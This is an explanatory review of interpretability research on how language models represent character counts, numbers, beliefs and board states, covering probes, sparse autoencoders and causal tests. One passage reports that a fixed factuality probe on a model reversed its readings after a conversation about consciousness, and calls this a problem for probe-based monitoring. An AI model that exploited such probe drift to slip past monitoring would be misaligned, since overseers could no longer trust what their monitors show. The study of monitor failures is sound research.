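Emails, source code and scanned articles often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains, but its input doesn't include the length of each token. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, lines have at most 50 characters, the current line has 42 and the next word, "aluminum.", would add ten more, so the model should start a new line.

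Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages follow a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. The model therefore doesn't store the count along a single direction, even though a linear probe for it had an $R^2$ of 0.985. The researchers had started with one-dimensional probes and made little progress. Ten sparse features then led them to the curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, that overlaps with its neighbours' ranges.

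The curvature helps keep neighbouring counts apart. Transformers rescale activations before most components read them, so counts that differ only in the length of a vector are hard to distinguish. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would solve this but take 150 dimensions. Suppose instead that the counts lie along half a circle, with neighbours 1.2° apart. Now add a second circle that turns five times as fast:

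$$v(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 5\theta,\ \sin 5\theta)$$

Every vector still has length one, but with only two more dimensions, neighbours are now about 3.6 times as far apart. As a side effect, the similarity between two counts separated by an angle $\Delta$, which is $(\cos\Delta + \cos 5\Delta)/2$, drops to −0.10 at 36° but rises again to 0.65 at 72°. Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar rebound in the real vectors and showed that it arises naturally when many values have to fit into a few dimensions.

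A curve also helps the model compare the count with the line width. Attention scores come from multiplying vectors. If both quantities were single numbers, their product would grow with either one and wouldn't peak near the end of a line. With curves, an attention head can rotate the count so that it lines up with a slightly larger line width, and the score then peaks when the line is nearly full. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model adds up the outputs of several, each tuned to a different distance from the end.

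The model also needs several heads to build the curve, because each head only averages and linearly transforms its inputs and so can add little curvature. Five heads in the first layer estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output is nearly a straight line, but the heads respond over different ranges and their outputs point in different directions, so the sum is curved. Together they predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and heads in the second layer help raise it to 0.97.

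Removing the six dimensions from an early layer had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model started a new line, even when they edited only the six dimensions. When they inserted "@@", a marker used in listings of code changes, the counting heads attended to it as if a new line had begun there, and the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

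The count is geometrically a continuous code, but it is still a separate variable that one can change with little effect on anything else. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a simple weighted sum can largely determine whether the word fits. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that the ten overlapping features and the curve describe the same thing. The description with discrete parts is valid but more complicated.

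### A curve that the model doesn't need

A model may not use the curvature in its activations for every task. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The model's activations for numbers lie on a curve, but the comparison relies on just one direction for each number. An attention head copies information about the first number to the position of the second, where the model adds the two:

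$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly perpendicular directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ convert each number into a position along its direction. Neurons in two layers then compare the numbers, first within limited ranges and then overall. Swapping activations only within the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ changed the answer about as reliably as swapping the full 3,584-dimensional activation.

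If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the same function, the formula is a tensor product representation, with the directions as roles and the numbers as fillers. So a model can store numbers on a curve and still compare them using something close to a symbolic code. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) asks what the rest of the curve is for and warns that researchers may misdescribe a mechanism if they assume it uses all the geometry they can see.

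### Storing order in the size of a vector

The circles and curves above each lie in a subspace that a linear method can isolate. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code without this property. They trained small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single state vector $h$, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. By the end of the input, $h$ has to contain the whole sequence.

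They first looked for a separate subspace for each position, using a version of distributed alignment search. For the smallest networks this failed completely, and so did a search for subspaces that store pairs of neighbouring tokens. The researchers then looked at the gates $z_t$, which control how much of each new token enters the state:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the new content, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. In the small networks, all the gates closed gradually during the input, so later tokens entered at a smaller scale. This suggested what the researchers call an onion representation, in which the size of a token's vector indicates its position.

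For example, a network could represent token a as (1, 0) and token b as (0, 1), scale the tokens in a three-token sequence by 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and add them. The sequence "a b b" is then (1, 0.11). To repeat it, the network outputs the dominant token, a, and subtracts (1, 0). That leaves (0, 0.11), in which b is dominant, so it outputs b, subtracts (0, 0.1), and does the same for the third token. No weighted sum of the two components can identify the second token directly, because it would have to give a and b different values, and then the first token would change the result ten times as much as the second.

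To test the idea, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector for every token and a scale for every position. They replaced one token with another by adding the difference between their vectors at the right scale. The percentage of successful edits, by number of units in the network, was:

| What the edit assumes | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
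| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Position as size (onion) | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Network size alone doesn't seem to explain why the linear searches failed, because the method worked on equally small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs. The probe results are consistent with the results of the edits. In networks with 64 units, both linear probes and small neural-network probes failed when reading the whole sequence at once. A probe that removed each token before reading the next was about 98% accurate.

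The last row of the table also shows that a successful onion edit isn't enough to identify an onion code. The edits worked on the largest networks, which store each position in its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the learned scales can imitate the way these networks' gates close one after another. The evidence that the small networks use an onion code therefore also depends on the linear methods failing on them.

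The onion code is non-linear, but it is symbolic by the definition used here because a token keeps the same direction in every position and one can replace it without changing the other tokens. Size can act as a role, as noted for tensor products, but the code has no separate place for each role. This seems to save space, since nine positions and 30 possible tokens would otherwise require 270 distinguishable directions in 48 or 64 dimensions.

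Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers or state space models, a newer kind of recurrent network. They suspect that similar codes could appear in both, because large models also have to fit many features into limited space. But an onion code suits information used in a fixed order, and language models usually need to access information in any order.

### A model's estimate of a distribution

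If a prompt lists random numbers that cluster around 500, a language model starts to predict more numbers around 500, with about the right spread. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used this to study how Llama-3.2-1B represents an uncertain estimate. They gave the model numbers drawn from normal distributions with different means and standard deviations. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the distribution. Its activations followed one curve as the mean changed and another, roughly perpendicular curve as the standard deviation changed. The researchers call such curves belief manifolds.

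Researchers trained a separate probe to recognise each of several means. The directions for neighbouring means were similar, but a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less useful for more distant pairs, so no single direction works for the whole range.

The curvature also affected steering. To move the estimate from 300 to 500, Sarfati and colleagues first added half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. The predictions moved to around 500 but spread out much more. Moving the activation along the curve instead kept the spread close to its original value of 100.

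An independent replication reproduced the curves, the probes' broad behaviour and the difference between the two ways of steering. Sarfati and colleagues had reported that the probe direction for an intermediate mean can be closely estimated from its neighbours' directions, but the replication found much lower similarities between estimated and actual directions, even with the original code. It also found that an apparent drop in the number of dimensions at the last layer depended on how the probes were trained.

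This study comes closest to finding parts that are not separable. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activation for any combination of mean and spread by adding one contribution from the mean and one from the spread, which should work if the two are separable. The predictions failed, and the replication found that the errors grew towards extreme combinations. The right edit for the mean may therefore depend on the spread.

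But mean and spread may be the wrong variables, as black and white were in Othello. For a normal distribution, the log probability of a number $k$ is

$$\log p(k) = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,k - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,k^2 + \text{constant}$$

A language model computes its scores as weighted sums of its rescaled final activations, so it would make sense for those activations to encode $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $1/\sigma^2$. A code that added these two contributions would fail a test for separate contributions from $\mu$ and $\sigma$, because $\mu/\sigma^2$ depends on both. Such a code can't fully explain the results, because a straight path between two means with the same spread would not have widened the predictions. Still, repeating the test with $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $1/\sigma^2$ would be an easy way to check whether $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are really entangled.

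### A probe that learns the curve

An ordinary linear probe for dates tries to predict the year itself. If the model encodes time along a curve, other functions of the year may be just as easy to read, such as whether a film came out in the 1980s. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, presents a probe that learns these functions from the data. Given activations $x_i$ with known values $z_i$, it looks for a smooth function $f$ and weights $w$ that minimise

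$$\sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w \cdot x_i - b\big)^2$$

The function must have a fixed variance, since otherwise $f = 0$ would be a perfect solution. The probe then finds further functions uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and estimates the direction $u_k$ in which each function $f_k$ shifts the activations. Together they give the curve:

$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots$$

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b, using about 29,500 songs, films and books and about 17,400 places in the United States. For dates, the most readable function was almost the year itself, but others were also readable, and together they roughly separated the decades. For places, the most readable function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude. After a rotation that favours functions concentrated in small areas, many of the functions picked out individual states. This fits the earlier suspicion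 that a coordinate probe may partly detect which region a place is in, though the rotation encourages such regions to appear.

Modell then added multiples of $\phi(z)$ to the activations for a title and asked the model for its release date. The edits raised the probability of years near the target, mostly when made in the first half of the network, but their effectiveness varied greatly with the target year. So the model seems to use the curve for dates.

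The method needs labelled values, and for large models perhaps tens of thousands of examples. It also assumes that the activation is the sum of the curve and everything else, so it can find curved parts but can't show that a code is inseparable.

The parts can also be surfaces, such as spheres. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) reports that most of the open models tested, with around 100 billion weights, contain a decodable spherical map of the night sky. The median error was as low as 12° to 21°, which is accurate enough to find the right part of the sky but not a particular star.

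### A weaker linear hypothesis

In its usual form, the linear representation hypothesis treats an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, define a weaker version that also allows curved pieces:

$$h = \sum_j a_j c_j + \sum_r p_r$$

Each $c_j$ is a fixed direction with a strength $a_j$, and each $p_r$ is a point on a curved piece, such as Friday's point on the circle of days. The pieces are nearly perpendicular to each other. The set of all such sums is a Minkowski sum.

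Mackey and colleagues also propose a way to separate the two kinds of term without knowing the pieces. When a feature on a straight line gets stronger, its vector moves in the direction it already points, whereas a point on a circle around the origin moves at right angles to its vector. One can therefore estimate the directions in which an activation can move (the tangent space) and split the activation into the part that lies along them and the part that doesn't.

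This split worked almost perfectly in a small network trained both to add numbers modulo 53 and to copy a short list of values. Keeping only the part along the tangent space preserved copying but reduced addition to chance, while keeping only the rest preserved addition but badly damaged copying. The split is less exact for other shapes, because a point on an irregular curve can move partly in the direction of its own vector.

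In three language models with 3 to 7 billion weights, most of the content that researchers could translate into words was in the linear part of the activations, except on tasks known to involve curved representations. However, they translated the activations with a refined version of the logit lens, which is a linear map and may work better on linear features.

The weaker hypothesis fits the circles and the character count well. It is also compatible with symbols, since each piece can serve as a slot and each point on it as a filler. But it rules out little unless the pieces are small. One could treat mean and spread as a single curved sheet, however entangled they are, and an entire onion code as a single piece with a point for every possible sequence. If pieces can be any size, any set of activations counts as one large curved piece, so the hypothesis can't be wrong.

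## Can knowledge lie in how activations change?

A probe can read each of the circles and curves described above from the activations at a single moment. In the opening f5 f6 e6 f4, White's f4 turns the discs on e4 and f5 white. One activation vector may encode the new board, but the rule for flipping discs relates that board to the one before it, so it makes sense to study how activations change from one move to the next.

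If each activation encodes the board, the steps between activations will follow the rules simply because the boards do. In a dynamic code, the step would also carry information that neither activation carries by itself.

### Illegal moves and short steps

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules of Othello in the steps of Othello-GPT. They considered three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without outflanking anything, and playing a move that only the opponent could legally make. (The last kind also outflanks nothing for the player who makes it.)

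They first trained linear probes on move lists that differed only in the latest move. One probe used the activation at that move to distinguish legal from illegal moves, with an AUROC of 0.94. Another classified the move as legal or by which rule it broke, and was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

They then built a score that needs no examples of illegal moves. If $z_t$ is the activation at move $t$, the length of the latest step is

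$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$$

They compared this with the average $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at the same point in legal games:

$$g_t = -\frac{d_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

A positive $g_t$ means the step is shorter than usual. The final score is the average of $g$ over the suspect move and the next three, minus the average over the four moves before, all multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$. If $g$ averages −0.1 before the suspect move and 0.6 from that move onwards, the score is about 1.0.

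To test the score, Cao and colleagues replaced a single move in each of 500 games with a legal or an illegal alternative. The score distinguished legal from illegal replacements with an AUROC of 0.68. The AUROC was 0.76 for illegal moves that outflank nothing and 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. Measuring the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder helped in some cases, and the best of eight designs reached about 0.75 overall.

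Illegal moves may produce shorter steps because they change less of the internal board, since a move that outflanks nothing flips no discs and every legal move flips at least one. If this is the reason, legal moves that flip only one disc should also produce relatively short steps. Comparing step length with the number of flips in legal games would test this.

The scores of legal and illegal moves overlap a lot. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the score flagged 66% of illegal moves but also 32% of legal ones. Othello-GPT rarely makes illegal moves when it generates games, and 885 of 1,000 generated games contained none. If about one move in 500 is illegal, fewer than one in 200 flagged moves would be illegal.

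Step length did better than the length of the activation vector or the angle between successive steps in eight of nine comparisons, so it is a reasonable measure. But Cao and colleagues ran no causal test, and they describe the link between step length and legality as a correlation. The neurons that flip discs on the internal board would change step length even if the network never used it. A probe can also read legality from one activation with an AUROC of 0.94, so the information is not confined to the steps.

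### Updating a belief

The moves of an Othello game determine the board. In other processes, the observed symbols only give clues about a hidden state, and the best a predictor can do is track a probability for each possible state. Together, these probabilities form a belief state. A precise rule determines how the belief state should change with each symbol, so researchers know what sequence of beliefs to look for.

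Take a process with three hidden states. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits a letter. State 1 emits A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, while states 2 and 3 favour B and C in the same way. An observer who has seen one A should believe in the three states with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the next letter is B, the update is:

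| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Allowing for a possible change of state | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Multiplied by the probability of B | 0.096 | 0.156 | 0.052 |
| Divided by the total, 0.304 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The three probabilities sum to one, so each belief corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each letter's update squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted region, and the next letter's update squeezes that region again. For suitable probabilities, the beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal.

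In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on Mess3, a process of this kind. They fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three probabilities, and the resulting points closely matched the predicted fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to only 20% of the data, but collapsed to the centre of the triangle when they shuffled the beliefs among the activations.

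Another process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Different beliefs can give the same odds for the next bit but different odds for later ones. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's representations matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (0.31). The network therefore keeps information that is useful only for later predictions. The researchers had to combine activations from all layers to recover this geometry.

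### How attention builds the belief

The exact update needs the previous belief, but a transformer can't feed a finished belief back into its early layers, just as it can't with a finished Othello board. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a one-layer transformer does instead. Attention starts from the belief $\pi$ of an observer who has seen nothing and adds a separate correction for each letter $z_s$:

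$$\pi + \sum_s \big[P(\text{current state} \mid z_s) - \pi\big]$$

Each correction is computed as if its letter were the only evidence. In the example above, a correction is multiplied by 0.55 at every later step, because the hidden state may have changed since. For the sequence A, B, the sum is (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), close to the exact (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). After a long run of As, the sum gives state 1 a probability of 0.93, but the exact probability is 0.82. The MLP then adjusts the sums so that they form approximately the right shape.

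These equations closely predicted the attention weights, the vectors that attention adds and the fractal halfway through the network. They also explained why networks with a single attention head did worse on processes whose hidden state changes often enough. The corrections for these processes have to alternate between positive and negative, which one head can't do because its attention weights can't be negative. Adding a second head solved the problem.

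The network therefore computes each belief from the letters rather than from the previous belief. Its knowledge of how the hidden state changes lies in the weights that determine how quickly attention fades with distance.

A belief can be continuous and still have separate parts. *Transformers learn factored representations* by Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) describes a network trained on data from five hidden processes running at once. Tracking them jointly would take 242 dimensions, but the trained network used about 10, with a separate subspace for each process. Even when dependencies between the processes made separate tracking less accurate, networks learned the separate version first and added dimensions later.

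### Does the network use the belief?

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran a causal test on the original Mess3 network. An ordinary regression probe read the beliefs almost perfectly, but moving the activations along its directions had virtually no effect on the output. About 92% of the probe's weight was on a direction in which the activations hardly vary. A ridge regression, which penalises large weights, had about 40 times the reading error, but edits based on it changed the predicted letters mostly as the theory predicts. So the network does use its beliefs, though the most accurate probe fails to show it. Testing on new sequences wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the ordinary probe was more accurate there too.

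Linear probes may be able to read beliefs even from an untrained network. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, X (2026) trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states. Linear probes read beliefs about the hidden state about as well from untrained copies as from the trained networks, and a record of the last four symbols worked as well or better. X also sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and counted how often one cluster followed another. When the symbols gave clear evidence about the state, these frequencies came fairly close to the true transition probabilities in both trained and untrained networks. Training helped when the evidence was less clear. When the evidence was very weak, the frequencies were no more accurate than with shuffled labels.

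Orderly steps between activations can therefore come from orderly input, so it would be useful to compare the step lengths that Cao and colleagues reported with those in an untrained Othello-GPT.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea had a language model write text while steering it along one of eight directions arranged in a ring, and the active direction changed over time by moving to a neighbour. A transformer with 110 million weights was then trained on the text alone. A probe on its activations identified the active direction for 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew how the text was made. A network trained on text with random jumps between directions reached 52%, so most of the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on the network learning the ring.

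The average activations for the eight states did reflect the ring. Out of 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted these averages best, but it did not stand out in the control networks. Jerpelea used only text from before the first change to exclude traces of the previous state. A network's knowledge of what tends to follow what can therefore appear in a static arrangement of its activations.

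### Estimating hidden cards in poker

In poker, the other players' cards are hidden. *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) trained a GPT-2-style model on more than two million computer-generated hands of poker. A linear probe identified the type of a player's hand, such as a pair, about 80% of the time, and a non-linear probe about 98%. The type follows from visible cards, so identifying it is similar to reading an Othello board. The non-linear probe might also work out part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activations.

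To look for beliefs, Kamel and colleagues hid all the private cards except one player's and trained a non-linear probe to predict that player's chance of winning. The predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulated games, accounting for about 35% of the variation. They interpret this as an internal representation of an uncertain situation.

That is possible, but the chance of winning already depends heavily on a player's own cards, so a probe could achieve this correlation even if the network didn't estimate the opponents' cards. A more informative test would keep the visible cards fixed and change the betting. If an opponent raises, a network that estimates hidden cards should assign a higher probability to that opponent having a strong hand, and editing this estimate should change the actions the network predicts.

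### Slow and fast parts of an activation

In ordinary text, some information changes with every word and some lasts for paragraphs. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that up to 80% of the variation in an activation could be predicted from the activations at the previous 500 tokens. Standard sparse autoencoders ignore this, because they treat each token's activation as independent of the others. Lubana and colleagues instead split each activation into two parts:

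$$x_t = x_{\text{predictable},t} + x_{\text{novel},t}$$

A small attention layer estimates the part of each activation that is predictable from earlier ones, and a sparse autoencoder describes the rest. In stories, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed between events. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, the predictable part grouped the words by the correct reading, while standard sparse autoencoders grouped them by the misleading one.

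The method looks for a part that changes slowly, so finding one is unsurprising. An intervention is a stronger test. Lubana and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a list of words generated by a random walk on a small graph, and the model learned from the list which words could follow each other. Swapping the current word's predictable part for another word's changed the model's predictions as expected for four of the nine words. None of the other codes they tried allowed such edits.

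*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a simpler approach. It trains one group of features to stay similar between neighbouring tokens and leaves the others free to change. Both methods use time to find features, but the features are parts of individual activations, so they are static representations that happen to change at different speeds.

### A dynamic code or a sequence of states?

The same is true of most of the results above, and the way transformers work gives a reason to expect it. A transformer can use the change between two positions only if some component compares them. That component adds its result to the residual stream, where a probe can often find it in a single activation. For example, Othello-GPT's current state represents which discs the latest move flipped.

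Something similar happens when a language model revises an estimate. Sarfati and colleagues gave a Llama model 1,000 numbers centred on 300 and then switched to numbers centred on 700. The centre of its predictions moved quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 numbers to return to normal. Activations from this period encode a wide spread, so even a single activation contains a sign of the model's uncertainty.

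A probe direction that seems to change meaning isn't necessarily evidence of a dynamic code. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. The probe's readings reversed for questions on that topic, so factual answers looked non-factual, but stayed roughly the same for general questions.

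This is a serious problem for anyone who monitors a model with a fixed probe. But the code could still be static if it depends on another variable, just as the colour of a disc labelled "mine" in Othello depends on whose turn it is. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a role during the conversation. A probe that accounted for the role might give consistent readings.

An intervention could distinguish a dynamic code from a sequence of states. Adding the same vector to two consecutive activations changes both states but not the difference between them, while adding it only to the second changes that state and the difference. If a later component uses only the difference, the second edit should affect it but the first should not. None of the studies above made this comparison.

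Networks trained to have regular steps would be a good place to start. Teoh and colleagues point out that predicting the next token does not require a transformer to develop a consistent rule for updating its activations, because attention can look up earlier tokens. Their extra objective, predicting the next activation, trains a second, smaller network to learn such a rule. They proved that a transformer that meets both objectives perfectly must hold a belief state. Researchers could examine the learned rule directly, but the transformer can run without it, so they would still have to test whether the transformer uses the steps.

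## Could a network hold knowledge that present tests miss?

A probe can miss knowledge because nobody thought to look for the right property, as happened with "mine" and "yours" in Othello. It can also miss knowledge stored in a form it can't detect. More flexible tests can detect more forms, but they sometimes find things the network doesn't represent.

### Searching without labels

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without first listing the properties they want to find. Goedecke describes the steps on a personal blog. Researchers run a large amount of text through a model, record the activations at one layer and train the sparse autoencoder on them. They then collect the texts that activate each item in its dictionary, and a person or a language model labels the item.

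For an activation $x$, a basic sparse autoencoder computes

$$z = \max(0,\ W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary items, usually scaled to length one, and $z$ gives the strength of each. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many items. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

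Neither term depends on what the network does with its activations, so the items need not match the network's own variables. Suppose the directions for "f5 is mine" and "f6 is mine" are perpendicular, and the two facts nearly always occur together. Two items, one for each direction, at strength 1 have a total penalty of $2\lambda$. One item halfway between the two directions, at strength 1.41, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Training will favour the merged item even if the network reads the two squares separately.

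Researchers can use board games to count what a dictionary misses. In 2024, Robert Huben looked for dictionary items that indicated what was on a single square in Othello-GPT, and found good ones for only 9 of 180 board features. Linear probes can recover nearly the whole board from the same network.

Karvonen and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a benchmark later that year, using networks trained on chess and Othello. One score, coverage, measures how well the best single item detects each fact about the board, averaged over the facts. Another measures how well the most precise items together can reconstruct the whole board. Dictionaries scored much higher on trained networks than on untrained ones, but lower than linear probes. The researchers improved the scores by gradually changing the sparsity penalty during training so that it came closer to counting the active items.

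Progress since then has been uneven. In the Leela chess network, Lin, Jin and colleagues found a feature that detects an opposing knight perfectly, but their features for tactical ideas were less accurate. Leela may be an easier case because it has a separate activation vector for each square, while Othello-GPT represents the whole board in one vector. In the chess network of Davis and colleagues, which reads move lists as Othello-GPT does, edits based on sparse autoencoders barely worked.

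Tests that rely on a dictionary can also miss whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model gets when its activations at one layer are replaced with the reconstruction from one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time. The model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that it is hard to convert a loss in prediction quality into computing power correctly. The figures are also two years old, but the problem applies to any dictionary with a sizeable error. The missing part could be noise, or it could be knowledge in a form that a sum of a few fixed directions can't express.

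### Stored linearly but not linearly readable

Even knowledge that does fit this form can escape a linear probe. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. One is that the activation is a sum of concept directions $a_i$, each multiplied by the concept's strength $z_i$:

$$x = \sum_i z_i a_i$$

The other claim is that every concept also has a probe direction $b_i$ for which $b_i \cdot x$ is close to $z_i$. Researchers have often treated the two claims as equivalent, but the second can fail when there are more concepts than dimensions.

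Take a layer with two units and three concepts. Let "cat" have the direction (1, 0), "dog" (0, 1) and "horse" (0.6, 0.8), and suppose only one is active at a time:

| What is active | Activation |
|---|---|
| Cat, at strength 2 | (2, 0) |
| Dog, at strength 2 | (0, 2) |
| Nothing | (0, 0) |
| Horse, at strength 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |

A linear probe for "horse" should give a positive score to the last row and negative scores to the others. But the last activation is a weighted average of the other three:

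$$(0.6,\ 0.8) = 0.3\,(2, 0) + 0.4\,(0, 2) + 0.3\,(0, 0)$$

The probe's score for the horse must therefore be the same average of three negative scores, which is negative, so no linear probe can succeed here.

A non-linear method can identify the correct concepts by looking for the simplest explanation of each activation. For example, (0.6, 0.8) could represent a horse at strength 1, or a cat at 0.6 plus a dog at 0.8. The method correctly chooses the horse because that explanation uses fewer concepts and a lower total strength.

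With many concepts, the difficulty comes from interference. A probe for concept $i$ computes

$$b_i \cdot x = \sum_j z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

so it also responds to any other active concept whose direction overlaps with $b_i$. If 20 other concepts are active at strength 1 and each adds 0.05, the total is 1, as much as the concept itself would contribute.

Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a layer needs to hold $m$ concepts when at most $k$ are active at once. With non-linear reading, about $k \log(m/k)$ are enough. Linear reading needs roughly $k^2 \log m$, give or take a factor of about $\log k$. Doubling the number of active concepts therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for non-linear reading and nearly quadruples those needed for linear reading. Both kinds of reading still allow far more concepts than dimensions, so the result shows only that language models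 have room for concepts that linear probes can't read, not that they hold any.

The direction used to read a concept may also differ from the direction that changes it. In an example from the paper, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but each concept's probe still reads it perfectly because the probe is perpendicular to the other concept's direction. Adding the probe direction for "cat" to an activation would generally change "happy" too.

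A sparse autoencoder has the same weakness as a linear probe, because its encoder computes each item's strength from one weighted sum and a threshold. Even if its dictionary contained the three correct directions, no item could be active for the horse above and inactive for the other three cases. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) identifies this fixed encoder as the main reason sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations of concepts. More training examples didn't solve the problem. Searching for the best combination of items separately for each activation is slower, but it substantially improved performance on new combinations of concepts, even with a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder.

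Some past failures of sparse autoencoders may therefore have come from reading a good dictionary badly. Repeating the Othello and chess benchmarks with this slower search would show how many of the missing squares it recovers. The search can't recover squares that the dictionary itself has merged.

### Tests that can find almost anything

Non-linear tests might find knowledge that linear tests are too weak to detect, but a flexible enough test can itself do the computation it is meant to find in the network.

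Geiger and colleagues give an example that shows how this happens. Recall the algorithm that takes four bits, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if both checks gave the same answer. Now take a circuit that computes the first check and the final answer, but never the second check by itself. Its last step just copies the answer. One can still translate its two stored values into the two checks, by defining the second check as 1 whenever the stored values are equal:

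| Input | Stored first check | Stored answer | Second check, by translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1110 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The translation passes every swap test. Suppose the input is 1100 and the researcher replaces the second check with its value from 1110, which is 0. To make the second check 0 while the first stays at 1, the translation has to change the stored answer to 0. The circuit then outputs 0, which matches the algorithm's output. The translation combined the two checks, although the circuit seems to have done it. A linear map couldn't have done this, since no weighted sum of the two stored values gives the second check. The same obstacle prevents a linear probe from reading black and white in Othello-GPT.

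Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it if they may use any reversible map.

The proof relies on different inputs producing different activations, and on each layer having some activation that leads to each possible output. The first property lets the map identify the input from the activation and calculate whatever variables the algorithm uses. After a swap, the map can calculate the algorithm's new answer and, because of the second property, choose an activation that makes the network output it. The map needs the network for little more than identifying inputs and producing outputs.

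The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues showed that untrained transformers almost certainly keep all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, but language models seem to satisfy it in practice.

### Matching an algorithm to a network that can't do the task

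Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps from data, since a proof that a suitable map exists doesn't mean that anyone could find it. They used distributed alignment search but replaced its usual linear map with a reversible neural network. They measured how often the output after a swap matched the algorithm's prediction.

One experiment used a small three-layer network that performs the equality task with lists of numbers in place of bits. With linear maps, the match to the algorithm with two checks was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest that the network has combined the checks by then. That evidence disappeared with non-linear maps, which gave a nearly perfect match in every layer. Non-linear maps also gave a match of over 80% on untrained networks.

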